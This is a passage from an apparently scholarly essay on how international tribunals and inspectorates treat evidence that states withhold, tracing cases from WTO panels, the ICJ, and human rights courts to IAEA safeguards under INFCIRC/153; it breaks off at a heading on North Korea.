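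The inference gave the panel a reason to discount Turkey's list of certificates, but Turkey might have lost even if it had supplied a complete set of copies. A ministry can approve more than 2,000 certificates over nearly four years and still suspend approvals for months at a time, and the panel observed that approvals would not cancel out a decision to suspend. The panel also asked for cases in which the authorities did not follow a letter of acceptance, and Turkey provided none. This failure was more revealing, because even a few such cases would have supported Turkey's claim that the letters were merely advice.

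### Secrets that only the panel may see

Canada, the United States and Turkey all cited confidentiality, but none persuaded the panel. Article 13.1 forbids a panel to reveal confidential information without permission from whoever supplied it. Panels can also add procedures that restrict who reads business secrets and how they are stored. For example, the WTO's *European Union – Certain Measures concerning Palm Oil*, on a dispute over European limits on palm oil fuels, lists separate working procedures for such information. When these protections are available, a government that still refuses has to explain why they are not enough.

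A government may reasonably reply that it does not trust the other side's lawyers with the information. WTO rules leave little room for evidence that only the panel sees, because each side must be able to answer the other's evidence. Appendix 4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding offers a partial solution for scientific or technical questions. A panel may appoint a group of independent experts, who can receive confidential information without passing it to the parties. The government that supplied the information must then provide a summary that leaves out the secrets. Managed access in chemical weapons inspections is a similar compromise. An expert group might not have helped in the Turkish rice dispute, because reading import certificates is not really a scientific question.

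### A written rule for subsidy cases

The annex that the United States mentioned is Annex V of the subsidies agreement. It covers subsidies that are lawful unless they harm other members, and sets up a procedure for collecting evidence of that harm. If the subsidising government does not cooperate, the complaining member presents its case using the evidence it has and the facts of the non-cooperation. The panel may fill gaps with the "best information otherwise available", and it "should draw adverse inferences" from non-cooperation by any party.

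Article 13.1 does not mention adverse inferences, so the Appellate Body had to derive the power to draw them from a panel's general task of finding facts. It used Annex V as support, writing in its aircraft report that it saw no logical reason for panels to have this power in disputes over subsidies that may be lawful but not in disputes over export subsidies, which are prohibited outright. It did not apply Annex V's stronger wording to other cases. If "should" expresses a duty in Annex V, as it does in Article 13.1, a panel applying Annex V would have less freedom to decline an inference than the aircraft panel had.

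Annex V also has two safeguards that the general rules lack. First, a representative appointed by the members helps to collect the evidence, and the panel must consider that person's advice on whether the requests were reasonable and whether each side tried to comply. This makes it harder for a party to win an adverse inference by demanding an impossible quantity of documents. Second, the panel should not ordinarily ask again for information that would help a party if it is missing because that party unreasonably refused to provide it. This discourages parties from holding back evidence and producing it later when it turns out to be useful.

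### Facts available in trade investigations

National authorities face similar refusals before a dispute reaches the WTO. A country that suspects foreign producers of receiving subsidies can investigate and impose an extra import duty. Its investigators send questionnaires to companies abroad and then visit them to check their accounts. Under Article 12.7 of the subsidies agreement, they may base their decision on the "facts available" if a company or government fails to provide necessary information within a reasonable time or significantly impedes the investigation.

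The rule allows investigators to replace missing information to reach an accurate result. They must use facts on their written record and consider all the evidence supported there, and they may not fill gaps with speculation. The US Department of Commerce has a harsher practice called "adverse facts available", in which it draws inferences against companies that do not cooperate. China challenged a version of it at the WTO. Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, reported that in 2017 the Appellate Body recognised the practice as a general norm but declined to rule on whether it was lawful.

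A Canadian complaint, *United States – Countervailing Measures on Supercalendered Paper from Canada* (2020), produced clearer limits. Commerce had asked Resolute, a maker of glossy magazine paper, about any "other forms of assistance" it had received. Neither Resolute nor the Canadian government reported any. When Commerce's staff visited the company, they found entries for assistance in its accounts but refused to accept information about the assistance's nature or value. Commerce then concluded from the omission that the entries were subsidies, and calculated their size using rates from an unrelated investigation instead of the sums in Resolute's ledger.

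The panel ruled that this broke Article 12.7. A question about any assistance could cover payments that had nothing to do with subsidies for the paper, so an incomplete answer did not prove that Resolute had hidden a subsidy. Commerce had to check what the entries were. The United States argued that finding new information so late created practical difficulties, but the panel held that inconvenience did not outweigh the company's right to a fair process. On appeal, the Appellate Body upheld the finding that this was an ongoing American practice, which Canada had traced through nine decisions since 2012. It read the panel as faulting Commerce for "mechanically concluding, without any further steps" that unreported assistance was a subsidy.

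The breadth of the question weakens the inference, because even a company that receives no subsidies might leave something out of its answer. Commerce was still reasonably concerned about deterrence. If investigators accept new figures whenever they find an undeclared payment, a company loses little by waiting to see whether they find it. But that concern does not justify using another investigation's rates when Commerce's staff had the company's accounts, which showed the actual sums. In *Armory v Delamirie*, by contrast, the jury had to guess the value of a jewel because nobody produced it.

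Commerce also used Resolute's rate, which came mainly from adverse facts, to set the duty for Canadian producers it had not individually investigated. The panel found this unlawful as well. Those producers had not refused to answer anything, and Resolute's omission was not evidence about what subsidies they had received.

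## Evidence held by one state at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, decides legal disputes between states. Like a WTO panel, it cannot search a ministry or jail a witness. Article 49 of its Statute, the treaty that governs its work, lets it call on the parties to produce documents or explanations, and it must take "formal note" of any refusal. Like the Hague Convention of 1899, the Statute does not specify what should follow from that note, so the judges have had to decide that themselves, starting with the Court's first case.

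### The minefield off Albania

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. More than 40 sailors died. Albania denied knowing about the minefield, and Britain could not question Albanian coastguards or read their logs.

Britain's more ambitious claim was that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's collusion. The claim relied heavily on a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days earlier. The judges found the collusion unproven. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case, such a grave charge needed "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

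Britain also argued that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing. The judges held that the mere presence of mines in Albanian waters did not make Albania responsible, even prima facie, and did not shift the burden of proof. But a state's exclusive control of its territory may make direct proof impossible for the victim, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) still requires these inferences to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania's control therefore let Britain rely more on indirect evidence without lowering the standard of proof.

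The judges inferred Albania's knowledge of the minelaying from two groups of facts, the first of which concerned its behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since at least May 1946, when a shore battery fired towards two British cruisers, and it insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. After the explosions it protested strongly when the British navy swept the strait for mines, but not about the mining of its waters. It did not warn shipping even after the sweep had found the mines. It also held no investigation, although Greece set up a commission of inquiry at once.

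The second group of evidence concerned whether the minelaying could have been seen from the shore. Naval experts appointed by the Court visited the area in January 1949 and estimated that laying the mines would have taken more than two hours and brought the minelaying vessels within about 500 metres of the shore. After a test at night, they concluded that coastguards keeping a normal lookout must have noticed the operation. The judges decided that Albania had known of the minefield and was responsible for failing to warn approaching ships.

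None of this was strictly an adverse inference, because the judges did not rely on a refusal to hand over evidence, though Albania's failure to investigate comes closest. A government that discovers a stranger's minefield off its coast would normally want to know who laid it, so indifference is much more likely if the government already knows. But that indifference is weak evidence that Albania helped to lay the mines, since a government that had only watched would also have preferred not to investigate. This helps to explain why the claim that Albania knew of the minelaying succeeded, while the claim that it had helped failed on much the same evidence.

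### The orders Britain withheld

Britain also withheld evidence. Albania complained that the British destroyers' voyage had violated its sovereignty because it was a show of force and not an innocent passage. When the Court asked for the orders behind the voyage, Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses declined to answer questions about them.

The judges drew no adverse inference from the refusal. They acknowledged that they could not know what the orders contained, but held that the refusal could not lead them to a different conclusion from the one the events supported. The ships' guns, for instance, had been in their normal peacetime position, and the judges found that the passage was innocent.

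The Court seems to have applied a double standard, because it ruled against Albania by inference but drew no inference against Britain for keeping its orders secret. The two situations do differ, since most navies would refuse to show such orders to a foreign government, whatever they contained, and there was direct evidence of how the ships had behaved. But the orders were better evidence of the voyage's purpose than the position of the guns, and the judges did not test the claim of secrecy, for example by asking to read the orders in private.

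The Court ruled against Britain over the minesweeping it had carried out in Albanian waters in November 1946 without Albania's consent. Britain argued that it needed to secure the mines as evidence before they disappeared. The Court held that this did not justify entering another state's waters, so a state that suspects a violation has no general right to collect the proof by force. The judges still used what the sweep had found.

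### When a state does not appear

Albania took no part in the last stage of the case, on compensation. Under Article 53 of the Statute, if a state does not appear or fails to defend itself, the other side may ask for a decision in its favour. The Court must first satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is "well founded in fact and law". A state's absence is therefore not an admission, and the Court has no equivalent of the default judgment that an American court can enter against a party that destroys evidence.

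*Corfu Channel* (1949), an order the International Court of Justice made that November, cites Article 53 among its grounds. The Court appointed two experts to check Britain's figures, and they valued one of the destroyers slightly higher than Britain had. The Court awarded the sum Britain had claimed, about £844,000 in all. It explained that Article 53 did not require it to verify every detail of an unopposed claim, a task that might be impossible.

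An absent state can still win part of its case. The United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua brought over American support for the Contra rebels. In 1986 the judges ruled against it on most points, but found too little proof that it had controlled the rebels' operations closely enough to be responsible for their crimes.

### Serbia's defence council records

In 1993 Bosnia and Herzegovina brought a genocide case against Yugoslavia, which by then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. Serbia was the respondent by the time of the 2007 judgment. Bosnian Serb forces had carried out most of the killing, and much of the case therefore depended on how far the Yugoslav government had directed them and what it had intended.

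The Supreme Defence Council, one of the top decision-making bodies in Belgrade during the war, kept records of its meetings. IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007) describes how they came to be hidden. In June 2003 the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a separate court in The Hague, ordered Belgrade to hand over records for the trial of the former president Slobodan Milošević. Serbia complied but cited national security, and the tribunal agreed to keep most of the material sealed. Bosnia could use only the redacted public versions, and only Serbia could ask the tribunal to lift the secrecy.

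Bosnia asked the ICJ twice to obtain full copies, but the judges declined both times. They observed that Bosnia already had "extensive documentation and other evidence", especially from the tribunal's files. Bosnia had also suggested that the Court might be free to draw its own conclusions from the missing passages. The judges wrote that they had "not failed to note" this suggestion, but they drew no such conclusions.

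The International Court of Justice found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, but that the evidence did not show Serbia was responsible for it or complicit in it. The court also found that Serbia had breached its duties to prevent genocide and to cooperate with the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and had not complied with the court's two interim orders from 1993.

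Al-Khasawneh, the Court's vice-president, thought this approach was seriously wrong. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, he wrote that the records could reasonably be expected to shed light on both central questions, Serbia's intent and its responsibility for what the Bosnian Serbs did. He pointed out that Article 49 requires the Court to note a refusal, but the majority had noted only the other side's suggestion. In his view, the Court would usually have shifted the burden of proof or allowed inferences more freely, and he quoted the Corfu Channel judgment in support.

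The quotation supports only half of the argument. In the 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the Court gave Britain more freedom to use inferences but expressly left the burden of proof unchanged. Even with the same freedom, Bosnia would have needed facts that left no reasonable doubt.

The majority's decision has a better defence than the reasons it gave. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, at least in part, and the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence of such a grave charge. Serbia's secrecy could add little to that evidence, because a government that had only paid and armed the Bosnian Serbs would also have wanted to hide minutes that would embarrass it and expose it to lesser claims. Suppose a government that had directed a genocide was certain to withhold the minutes, and one that had only financed the army would do so 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be only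 1.25. International judges had also approved the secrecy, so it was not simply defiance. And since the ICJ never ordered Serbia to produce the full records, there was arguably no refusal for it to note under Article 49.

This justifies not drawing an inference, but it is a poor reason for not requesting the documents. If the removed passages were important and Serbia's silence was ambiguous, reading them was the obvious way to settle the matter. Sakib Softić, Bosnia's representative, told IWPR that the Court had said it already had enough evidence to decide. Yet the judges later found the evidence insufficient, and Bosnia, which had asked for more, lost.

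During an earlier investigation by IWPR, a Serbian official said a major concern was that the records might influence the ICJ case if they became public. This makes Serbia's motive look worse, because national security was evidently not the only reason for the secrecy. Still, a party can fear that a document will damage its defence without believing that it proves genocide.

More is now known about what the council discussed, but this does not show how the ICJ would have ruled. Zoran Lilić, a former Yugoslav president, testified at the Milošević trial that the council decided in 1993 to formalise its support for Bosnian Serb officers through the Yugoslav army's 30th Personnel Centre. Published extracts indicated that Belgrade was still paying such officers in 1998. The ICJ had accepted that Belgrade gave the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support, so further proof of payments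 would probably have changed little.

The judges at the Milošević trial had access to the sealed records. In June 2004, halfway through the trial, they ruled that there was enough evidence for a court to find that Milošević was a participant in a plan to destroy part of the Bosnian Muslims. The ruling addressed only whether a conviction was possible, and he died before they reached a verdict.

The tribunal also used council minutes in its trial of Momčilo Perišić, who had headed the Yugoslav army's general staff. The minutes helped show that he had pressed for continued aid to the Bosnian Serb army. The trial judges convicted him in 2011 of aiding war crimes and crimes against humanity, but an appeals chamber acquitted him in 2013 because the evidence did not show that he had directed the aid specifically towards crimes. The prosecutors had not charged him with genocide. His case suggests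 that the minutes were strong evidence of support but weaker evidence of a shared intent to destroy, though the trial concerned only his conduct and did not examine everything the council knew.

### A public authority's own paperwork

The judges were firmer in 2010, when the missing evidence was routine paperwork. Guinea had sued the Democratic Republic of the Congo on behalf of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom Congolese authorities arrested in 1995 and deported in January 1996. One of Guinea's claims was that officials had denied him the procedural protections the law required.

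A claimant usually has to prove what it alleges, but it is hard to prove that something did not happen. In *Diallo*, the judges held that Guinea could not generally be expected to do so. A public authority that has followed the proper procedure can normally produce documents showing that it did. The judges expected each side to prove the facts it was best placed to establish. They did not shift the whole burden to Congo, as human rights courts sometimes do when a person disappears in state custody.

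One dispute concerned the duty to tell a detained foreigner that he may contact his consulate. Late in the case, Congo claimed that officials had told Diallo this orally, but it offered no evidence, and the judges found a violation. Guinea also claimed that guards had mistreated Diallo and threatened him with death, but the judges found this unproven. No official form would show that guards had not threatened a prisoner, so the lack of one did not support Guinea's claim.

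The judgment contains two cautions that would also matter for a lost operating log. Whether missing paperwork suggests a breach depends on whether the duty normally produces a written record, and on how much time has passed, because even a careful ministry may have discarded a form after 15 years.

The reasoning in *Diallo* would not have helped Bosnia much. A state that arrests someone should be able to show that it followed the rules, but states do not keep records that prove they did not intend genocide.

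### The Gambia v. Myanmar

The ICJ faced both obstruction and the problem of intent in a case about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In 2017 Myanmar's army carried out what it called clearance operations, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019. Myanmar had refused to let a United Nations fact-finding mission into the country, so the investigators had to rely on interviews with refugees, satellite images and other evidence from outside.

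In January 2020, early in the case against Myanmar, the Court ordered the state to preserve related evidence and prevent its destruction, according to Burma Campaign UK's *International Court of Justice*. Albania and Serbia had been under no such order.

Myanmar nevertheless argued that the mission's findings were incomplete. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) reports The Gambia's reply that Myanmar was trying to disqualify the evidence because of gaps that its own refusal to cooperate had caused. The article recommends combining the mission's work with tested witnesses, satellite images, documents from the time and adverse inferences from obstruction. Rejecting Myanmar's argument is easier than drawing those inferences, because a tribunal can refuse to let a state benefit from gaps it created without assuming anything about what the missing evidence would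 have shown.

Obstruction is a good reason to treat a count as a minimum, but it cannot establish a higher one, as the dispute over the death toll illustrates. The mission had estimated that 10,000 people died. The Standard's *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence* (2026) reports that one of The Gambia's lawyers called this figure conservative, accused Myanmar of destroying evidence to hide the true scale, and cited projections of more than double. The judges found that the evidence supported the estimate of 10,000 as a minimum, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide to the judgment.

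On 19 November 2026, the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against a state. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, explains in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the judges relied mainly on the work of bodies set up by the United Nations. In the Bosnian case, the Court had been able to draw on the judgments of a criminal tribunal.

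These bodies had used different standards of proof. The fact-finding mission had required only reasonable grounds to believe something, a standard well below the ICJ's. The judges therefore used its findings with some caution, though they considered its methods rigorous, as Milanovic recounts in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). They gave considerable weight to reports by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which had collected evidence with the criminal standard in mind. This made Myanmar's refusal less damaging to The Gambia's case, because the judges did not have to choose between an adverse inference and no evidence at all.

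The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) discusses Myanmar's non-cooperation in four of its 646 paragraphs, while considering how much weight to give the evidence. Its separate discussion of intent does not list Myanmar's refusal to cooperate among the factors, which include discriminatory laws, hate speech, sexual violence, and the burning and razing of Rohingya villages combined with the resettlement of other communities on the land. Razing a village also removes traces of what happened there, but here the judges counted it as part of the conduct from which they inferred intent.

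Myanmar objected that inferring intent from such a list would create a presumption and reverse the burden of proof. According to a reply on the law and policy website Just Security, Myanmar had no legal duty to prove its innocence, and could either offer another explanation or accept a higher risk that the judges would infer intent.

The judges kept the strict test for intent from earlier cases, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the conduct. Myanmar said its army had been fighting an armed group that had attacked police and army posts. The majority accepted that the attacks happened but found many features of the army's operations inconsistent with counter-insurgency. The six dissenters agreed that the army had committed serious abuses but thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation too. In their view, the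 evidence would not have proved genocidal intent even if all of it were true. *Gambia v. Myanmar* (Cohen and Shany, 2026) makes a related criticism, that the judgment makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing.

An adverse inference would have done little to resolve this disagreement, because the refusal to cooperate is nearly as likely whether the army's commanders meant to drive the Rohingya out or to destroy them. A government that had ordered only a mass expulsion would also have kept investigators out, since that is itself a grave crime. The army's operational orders might have shown which the commanders intended.

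## Human rights courts and evidence only the state holds

Human rights courts have been more willing than the ICJ to hold missing evidence against a state. An early and influential case came from Honduras, where heavily armed men in civilian clothes kidnapped a student, Manfredo Velásquez, from a car park in Tegucigalpa on 12 September 1981 and drove off in a car without number plates. The authorities denied holding him. Three petitions asking judges to order the authorities to produce him failed, as did two criminal complaints, and he never reappeared.

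The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigates complaints against states in the Americas, took the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. As the accuser, it would normally have had to prove what happened to Velásquez. It argued that direct proof would be impossible because governments make people disappear to leave no evidence. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras*, decided in July 1988, the Court allowed the Commission to prove its case by showing that officials carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, and then linking Velásquez to that practice. The Commission could use circumstantial evidence for both, but because the charge was so serious, the evidence had to establish the truth "in a convincing manner".

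The evidence of a practice of disappearances was strong. Between 100 and 150 people had disappeared from 1981 to 1984. The kidnappers often used cars with tinted windows, which required an official permit, and at least once a patrol stopped them and let them go after they showed identification. A former soldier said he had served in the army unit that carried out the kidnappings. Officials had also denied holding people who later turned up in their custody, which made their other denials hard to believe.

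The judges linked Velásquez to the practice through his political activities, which officials considered dangerous, and the method of the kidnapping. They also counted the official denials in his case as part of the pattern. This was weaker evidence, because a government that had nothing to do with a kidnapping would deny it too. More direct testimony came from the former soldier, who repeated a lieutenant's account of the killing, and from another prisoner, who said that a man in the next room had given his name as Manfredo Velásquez and asked for help.

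### What Honduras's silence added

Honduras attacked the witnesses' motives but offered no evidence on the merits. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights wrote that the way Honduras ran its defence "would have sufficed to prove many of the Commission's allegations". It applied the principle that silence or evasive answers can count as an acknowledgement of the allegations, unless the record points the other way. The court reasoned that because a state controls the means of checking what happens on its territory, it cannot rely on a lack of evidence that only it could supply. It added that the case was not a criminal trial, since its purpose was to protect and compensate victims.

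Rather than decide the case on silence, the judges admitted late evidence, ordered more and summoned army officers to testify. This was wise, because silence about a single kidnapping is weak evidence. A government that knows nothing about a crime also has nothing to produce, although it could at least show that it had looked. Suppose silence is twice as likely from a guilty government as from an innocent one. If the other evidence puts the chance of official involvement at 10%, silence raises it to about 18%. If proof of a practice and a matching method have already raised the chance to 80%, silence raises it to about 89%, so most of the increase from 10% comes from the practice and the matching method.

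### Deaths in custody

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights, has a more specific rule for people in detention. Agit Salman died after Turkish police in Adana took him into custody. He had a broken breastbone, a bruised chest and a swollen left foot. The government said that the stress of arrest had given him a heart attack and that officers had broken the bone while trying to revive him.

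In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights kept its usual standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt", but held that strong presumptions can help to meet it. Such presumptions arise from injuries and deaths when the events lie "wholly, or in large part, within the exclusive knowledge of the authorities", as they do in a police cell. The authorities then have to provide a convincing explanation. Two foreign pathologists thought a single blow had probably caused both the dead man's bruise and his fracture, and the court found that Turkey had not accounted for his death.

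The presumption rests on facts that Salman's widow could establish without the police: he was apparently healthy when they detained him, and he died in their custody with fresh injuries. Nobody else had control of him in between. Because outsiders can enter a strait without the coastal state's help but cannot enter a police cell that way, the rule goes further than the Corfu Channel judgment, in which Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof.

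The judges went beyond the presumption and found that the police had tortured Salman. The injuries to his foot and ankle were consistent with beating on the soles, a method that European inspectors had reported as common at the same police headquarters. A Turkish court had acquitted the officers for lack of medical evidence, but the evidence was lacking largely because of flaws in the state's own autopsy. The doctor had not taken proper photographs or tissue samples from the bruises, so they were hard to date. The Court treated the inadequate investigation as a separate violation.

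### A photocopied military report

The custody rule does not help a family if the state denies that it ever detained the person. In *Timurtaş v. Turkey* (European Court of Human Rights, 2000), a father said that soldiers had captured his son, Abdulvahap, in August 1993. No eyewitness to the capture testified, and the father's main evidence was a photocopy of a military report that recorded it.

The government called the photocopy unreliable. To show how easily anyone could alter such a document, its representative produced versions he had changed himself, including one with his own name in place of another captive's. The government said the genuine report with that reference number was a different document, which it could not hand over because it contained military secrets.

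The Court inferred from this refusal that the photocopy was authentic. It pointed out that the officials investigating the case, none of whom were Turkish, could have compared the two documents without taking in the contents of the secret one. If the photocopy was a forgery, Turkey could therefore have shown this at almost no risk to its secrets, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for not doing so. The officer named as the report's author also supported the inference by admitting that the signature looked like his.

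This inference established only that the report was genuine, and so that soldiers had detained Abdulvahap. The judges concluded that he was dead because he had been missing for six and a half years, the authorities wanted him for alleged activities with the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, and unacknowledged detention in that region was dangerous for such a person. Gölcüklü (2000), in *Case of Timurtas v. Turkey, partly dissenting opinion of Judge Gölcüklü*, objected that the violation rested on a "mere – unfounded – 'presumption'". Most members of the commission that investigated the case had thought he had very probably died in detention, but wanted concrete evidence before finding a violation of the right to life.

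The objection has some force, because the Court was estimating what usually happened to such prisoners. But the father argued that requiring more proof would reward the government for explaining nothing. Once the Court accepted that soldiers detained his son, the government was best able to show that he had left custody alive.

### Refusal as a breach in itself

Article 38 of the European Convention requires states to "furnish all necessary facilities" for the Court's examination of a case. If a state withholds evidence without a satisfactory explanation, the Court may draw an adverse inference and also find a breach of Article 38. EHRAC's *Imakayeva v. Russia* summarizes a 2006 judgment on disappearances in Chechnya in which the Court used Russia's failure to disclose information to help establish that the victims were last seen in the authorities' hands, and also found that Russia had breached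 Article 38.

Russia often cited a provision of its criminal procedure code when it withheld files on Chechnya. The European Court of Human Rights noted that in many similar cases Russia had handed over such files without mentioning the provision. Selective refusal is more revealing than a blanket policy because it suggests that something in the withheld file explains the refusal.

*Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, shows that a state can breach Article 38 even if the main complaint fails. Soviet authorities killed Polish prisoners of war in 1940, many of them near Katyn. Russian prosecutors closed an investigation into the killings in September 2004, and the decision to close it became a state secret. Relatives of the victims complained about the investigation and their own treatment by the authorities. Russia refused the Court's repeated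 requests for a copy of the decision.

The judges held by thirteen votes to four that they had no power to examine the complaint about the investigation, because the killings took place 58 years before Russia joined the Convention. They found by twelve votes to five that Russia had not subjected the relatives to inhuman treatment. But they held unanimously that Russia had broken Article 38. Russia had argued that its duty to assist the Court was "derivative" and did not apply without an admissible complaint. The Court replied that states must respect the duty whatever the outcome of the case. Otherwise a government could decide for itself that a complaint was hopeless and ignore requests for evidence.

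Russia also relied on national security. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that it was poorly placed to second-guess such claims, but found that the Russian courts had not properly examined why a decision about events more than seventy years old should remain secret. Russia had not asked for restricted access to the document or a closed hearing. Dissenting judges in the Court's earlier ruling on the same case had been more sympathetic to Russia, and noted that the relatives' Russian lawyers had been allowed to see the decision. That arguably helps the relatives more, because it is harder to see why judges could not read a document that private lawyers could.

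An adverse inference would have been useless here, because Moscow had admitted responsibility for the killings in 1990 and no inference about the contents of the decision could have given the Court jurisdiction. Article 38 still allowed the Court to record the refusal as a breach. But the breach cost Russia little, because the Court awarded the relatives no compensation and nothing for legal costs beyond the legal aid they had already received.

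### Russia's absence from the Ukraine case

Russia withdrew much further in the case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought over the conflict in eastern Ukraine, the 2022 invasion and the shooting down of flight MH17, which killed 298 people. At first it took part but gave evasive answers. It would not say whether Igor Girkin, a separatist leader, had worked for its security service. It sent its last message in March 2022, filed no defence on the merits and did not attend the hearing in June 2024.

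In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights did not treat Russia's absence as an admission, although its rules allow it to draw inferences when a party does not participate. The applicants still had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than at the earlier admissibility stage. The Court also looked up rules of the law of war that might have helped Russia, and noted that it had spent considerable time making sure the absence did not prejudice Russia.

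Most of Ukraine's claims alleged an "administrative practice", which means repeated violations that the authorities officially tolerate. Both the repeated violations and the official tolerance needed evidence. For the violations, the judges gave significant weight to the factual findings of a United Nations commission of inquiry, which had interviewed hundreds of people and inspected graves and places of detention. They also relied on expert missions from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. They were more cautious about the investigators' legal conclusions and applied their own standard of proof, as the ICJ later did with the reports on Myanmar. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the annexes to the judgment run to almost 2,000 pages.

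The judges based their finding of official tolerance on the scale of the abuses, the many public reports of them and the involvement of central authorities in moving and screening civilians. They also found no evidence that Russia had investigated its own forces, although it had opened investigations into alleged war crimes by Ukrainians. This last ground is the closest to an inference from missing evidence. The inference is fairly strong because investigations leave files, and a government accused of tolerating abuses has good reason to produce them.

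In the MH17 case, the Court also found that Russia's obstruction violated the Convention. International investigators had suspended their work in 2023 because the remaining evidence about the missile's crew and who decided to supply the weapon was in Russia. The Court could hold Russia responsible without identifying these people because it attributed the acts of both the separatists and Russian forces to Russia. It treated Russia's failure to cooperate with the investigators as part of a separate violation of the right to life, which includes a duty to investigate deaths. It also found that Russia had broken Article 38 by withholding information from the Court.

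### Disputes between equal states

The 2025 judgment came from a dispute between states, which suggests that rules developed for individuals can also apply between governments. But it is limited evidence for arms treaty disputes. Ukraine was complaining about the treatment of people in places its own officials often could not enter, so its position was close to that of the father in *Timurtaş*. A government that accuses another of breaking an arms treaty may have satellites, spies and allies who share intelligence. It still cannot look inside the other side's buildings, but it needs a presumption less than a family does.

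The custody rule depends on a known starting point, such as a prisoner's good health when detained. It would fit a case in which inspectors had counted and sealed a stock of nuclear material and some of it later went missing, because the state had sole control of the material and nobody disputed the original amount. It fits an undeclared site badly, because inspectors who have never been inside don't know what was there. The Honduran approach is also hard to transfer, because it relied on more than a hundred similar disappearances, whereas an arms dispute may concern a single building.

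Mistakes may also do more harm in weapons disputes than in human rights cases. The Inter-American Court accepted silence as evidence partly because it was awarding reparation rather than punishing a criminal. Wrongly finding that a state has built forbidden weapons could lead to sanctions or even war, which would harm many people who had no say in the state's refusal.

Article 38 is easier for a treaty body to adopt, because a court can find a breach without guessing what the evidence contains. In *Janowiec* the European Court tied the duty to individuals' right to complain, but in 2025 it enforced the duty in a case between states. A treaty body would need similar powers to decide which evidence it requires and to test a claim of secrecy. States would find those powers harder to accept if a military rival could read what they disclosed. In *Timurtaş*, only neutral investigators would have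 seen the secret report. The European Court added a procedure for highly sensitive documents in September 2023, but Russia had stopped replying eighteen months earlier. The Ukraine case therefore could not show whether such protection would persuade a reluctant state to cooperate.

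## When inspectors report that they cannot verify: North Korea, Syria and New START

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, can act when evidence is missing without guessing what it contains, much as the European Court can under Article 38. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, on their nuclear material. Each signs an agreement with the Agency that follows a standard text from 1972, INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 19 of that text, if inspectors are "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, the Agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, may report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

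### Why the Board need not prove diversion

Diversion means using nuclear material for a prohibited purpose. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, argues that this covers material the state never declared, since otherwise a state could escape the ban by declaring nothing. The negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement doubted that inspectors could ever prove diversion. According to the negotiating history that Carlson quotes, they wrote paragraph 19 so that the Board could act even without a definitive finding that a state had broken its agreement.

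Suppose the Board puts the chance that a state has diverted plutonium at 20%. It cannot say that diversion probably happened, but it cannot rule it out either, so paragraph 19 applies. The Board can use the paragraph without believing that the state diverted anything, which makes it a separate ground for action rather than an adverse inference. It is not a presumption either, since the Board does not treat diversion as a fact. Its effect is closer to moving the burden of proof. Brazil lost its claim over the ASA loan because the evidence was insufficient, whereas under paragraph 19 insufficient evidence counts against the inspected state. But the result is a report to the Security Council, which is much less than a ruling that the state tried to build a bomb.

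The paragraph covers too much if read literally. Fisher and Mayhew, in *Safeguards non-compliance and the utility of arbitration under safeguards agreements*, give the example of a nuclear plant in a war zone that inspectors cannot safely reach. The Agency could not verify what had happened to the material there, though the state might have done nothing wrong. The text gives states some protection by requiring the Board to consider how much assurance the existing inspections provide and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If a state has a good reason to limit access temporarily, such as a major safety problem, it must work out another arrangement with the Agency. Carlson reserves the term "refusal of cooperation" for states that make no honest effort to find one.

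The Board can also act under Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute, which requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* treats this and paragraph 19 as two routes to a non-compliance finding. Carlson thinks a refusal to cooperate is enough by itself for such a finding, because it defeats the purpose of the agreement whether or not the state is hiding a diversion.

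Carlson is harder on states that fail to declare material. He thinks the Agency should presume that the omission may be part of a plan to divert, and that the state must then show it was not. Even so, the Board did not find South Korea non-compliant in 2004, or Egypt a few years later, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. Carlson points to poor training and weak national oversight in both countries. Such an innocent explanation is persuasive only if inspectors can check it, so a state that has made mistakes has good reason to let them in.

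### North Korea's mismatched samples

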